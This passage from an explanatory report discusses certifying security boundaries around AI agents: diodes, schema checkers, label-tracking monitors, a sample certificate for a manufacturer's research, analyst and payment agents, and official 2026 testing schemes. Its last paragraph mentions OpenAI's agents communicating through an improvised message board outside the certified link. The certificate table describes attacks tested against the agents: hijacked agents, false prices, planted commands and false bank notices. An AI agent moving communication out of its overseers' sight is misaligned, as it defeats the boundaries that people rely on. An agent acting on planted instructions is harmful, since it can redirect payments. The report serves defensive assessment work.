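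The diode is the easiest of these to certify, and governments have long experience with it. A schema checker is also familiar, but the assessor needs to look for flaws in the code that reads each message as well as in the rules.

The monitor is the least mature of the three conventional components. In one test, FIDES failed to track most flows between sessions or agents, so an assessor would need to examine saved files, shared memory and messages between agents as well as single runs. The existing formal proofs concern small programming languages, so they could support an assessment but not replace it.

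A test of the model's judgement could still help a buyer choose between two filters. But it would only be a measurement, and the company should not treat it as permission to put free text on a path that leads to payments.

### A certificate for the manufacturer's three agents

Suppose the manufacturer adopts a strict version of the controls. The research agent sends a nightly file of prices through a diode, and the analyst agent compares them with the private records on a machine the company owns. The payment agent can ask ordinary code to pay an invoice but cannot choose the account. A certificate might then contain these entries.

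| Entry | What the certificate might state |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The research agent and the web are on the low side. The other two agents, their models and the supplier records are on the high side. The two sides share no memory, logs or tools. |
| Flow into the high side | Each entry in the nightly file contains a listed supplier, a price, a delivery time and whether the part is in stock. |
| Flows within the high side | The analyst agent shows its comparison to the buyer and sends the payment agent the numbers of open invoices. |
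| Flows out of the high side | Ordinary code pays the account on record and emails the supplier a fixed confirmation with the invoice number, amount and date. |
| Endorsements | The buyer may place an order after reading the comparison. Ordinary code accepts an invoice number if it matches an order and a delivery. An employee may change an account number after phoning the supplier on the number already on file. |
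| Declassification | The confirmation releases three facts about a payment to the supplier who received it. |
| Tested attacks | Testers took over the research agent and sent malformed files, forbidden values and false prices. They then replaced the output of both high-side models with their own commands. |
| Results | No supplier record reached the low side through the diode, and no money went to an account that was not on record. |
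| Remaining risks | A false price may lead the buyer to a worse supplier. A misled agent may pay a genuine invoice early, and its choice of when to pay could signal a little information to a supplier. |
| Reassessment | The company adds a field, tool, link or exception, changes the checking code or label policy, or discovers a breach. The certificate expires after a year in any case. |

The statement of remaining risks follows the British model, and the site-specific boundary and yearly renewal follow the American one. Without the statement of risks, a reader might assume that the certificate covers bad purchases as well as stolen money.

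Replacing a high-side model with another on the same machine does not trigger reassessment. The testers assumed that both models were hostile, so a new one should not be able to do anything they didn't already try. The company would still want to check that the new model compares prices properly. If the certificate relied on the analyst's model to recognise false bank notices, every update to that model would cast doubt on the certificate.

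The nightly file cannot carry the false bank notice because it has no field for an account number. An attacker could still phone the company and try to persuade an employee to accept a new account. The certificate can describe the required call back to the supplier, but site inspectors would have to check whether employees make it.

The payment agent may no longer need a language model. Ordinary software could submit invoice numbers, and assessors would find it easier to test. The analyst agent has more use for a model because it has to explain a comparison to the buyer, and letting it write prose does less harm because the prose goes only to a screen.

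### Official schemes for agents in 2026

As of early December 2026, none of the following official efforts certifies an agent, or a gateway between agents, for use at a stated boundary. Singapore has come closest to a working assessment scheme. On 14 October, its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a guide to testing agents. The same day, the Authority's subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, accredited its first five AI testing firms.

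According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), the guide has four steps: an organisation identifies the risks, designs tests, analyses the results and logs, then keeps monitoring and retesting. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, writes that the tests examine which tools and information an agent used, whether it respected its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. This is a sensible way to look for the side paths between agents that a check of final answers would miss.

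The accreditation applies to the testing firms, each for particular kinds of test only. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that it does not guarantee that an AI system is safe. An assessment covers the system as it was when tested, and leaves out later updates, differences in deployment and risks from connections to other companies' systems. These exclusions are understandable in a new scheme, but they cover much of what the manufacturer would want to know about its supplier's agents.

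*UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (Computing & Business, 2026) reported on 2 December that Conscium will run a British pilot to test agents before deployment by placing them among simulated colleagues and adversaries. *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reported the launch of a separate consortium that aims to build trust in AI more generally. The maker of an agent gateway could also apply for the NCSC's existing Cyber Resilience Testing, which accepts any connected product but would not examine how well the gateway filtered messages.

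The United States is still preparing standards. NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists it as "under deliberation". On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy is meant to inform later guides to assessing security, so it would help assessors describe their tests but is not an assessment.

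The NSA, which runs the approval system for cross-domain products, has so far offered only voluntary guidance for agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), recommends ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action, so the definition would exclude a payment caused by a planted instruction. The guidance from six national agencies on adopting agents is also advisory and does not certify anything.

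### Is a certificate worth the trouble?

A certificate would be most valuable between companies. At present the manufacturer has to ignore its supplier's "trusted" labels and assume that anything it sends the supplier may be passed on. An independent assessment of how the supplier's monitor handles labels would give the manufacturer some grounds for relaxing both precautions. Many customers could also rely on one laboratory's assessment of a gateway instead of each testing it poorly themselves.

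Cost is a serious objection, because few manufacturers could spend millions of dollars and several years on a boundary for three agents. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells cross-domain products, welcomes the stricter rules in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, but expects them to affect cost and performance and to drive some vendors out of even this established market. A small company would probably have to buy a certified gateway and pay only for an assessment of its own formats, labels and exceptions.

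Accreditation delays can make a system less secure if a company has to wait for approval before fixing a flaw. Developers may also replace an agent's model before a year-long assessment has finished. Certifying only the checking code would help, because that code should change less often than the model. Urgent repairs would still need a faster route, such as an immediate patch followed by a test of the changes.

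Another unresolved question is who keeps the evidence current. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2024), an academic study of the British method, calls it "a difficult question" whether developers should have to maintain their documentation, and says such a requirement would probably discourage adoption at first. Outdated evidence would be particularly misleading for agents, because someone can add a tool or a shared folder in an afternoon.

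The hardest objection to answer is that certification can create false confidence. A buyer may see the word "certified" and conclude that the agents are safe, when the assessor tested only the gateway. Attackers would have good reason to look for a path around the gateway. Certifying some other link, however rigorously, would not have kept OpenAI's agents off their improvised message board. This is a good argument for keeping the American practice of inspecting each site after installation, and for giving inspectors enough access to look for connections that aren't on the diagram.
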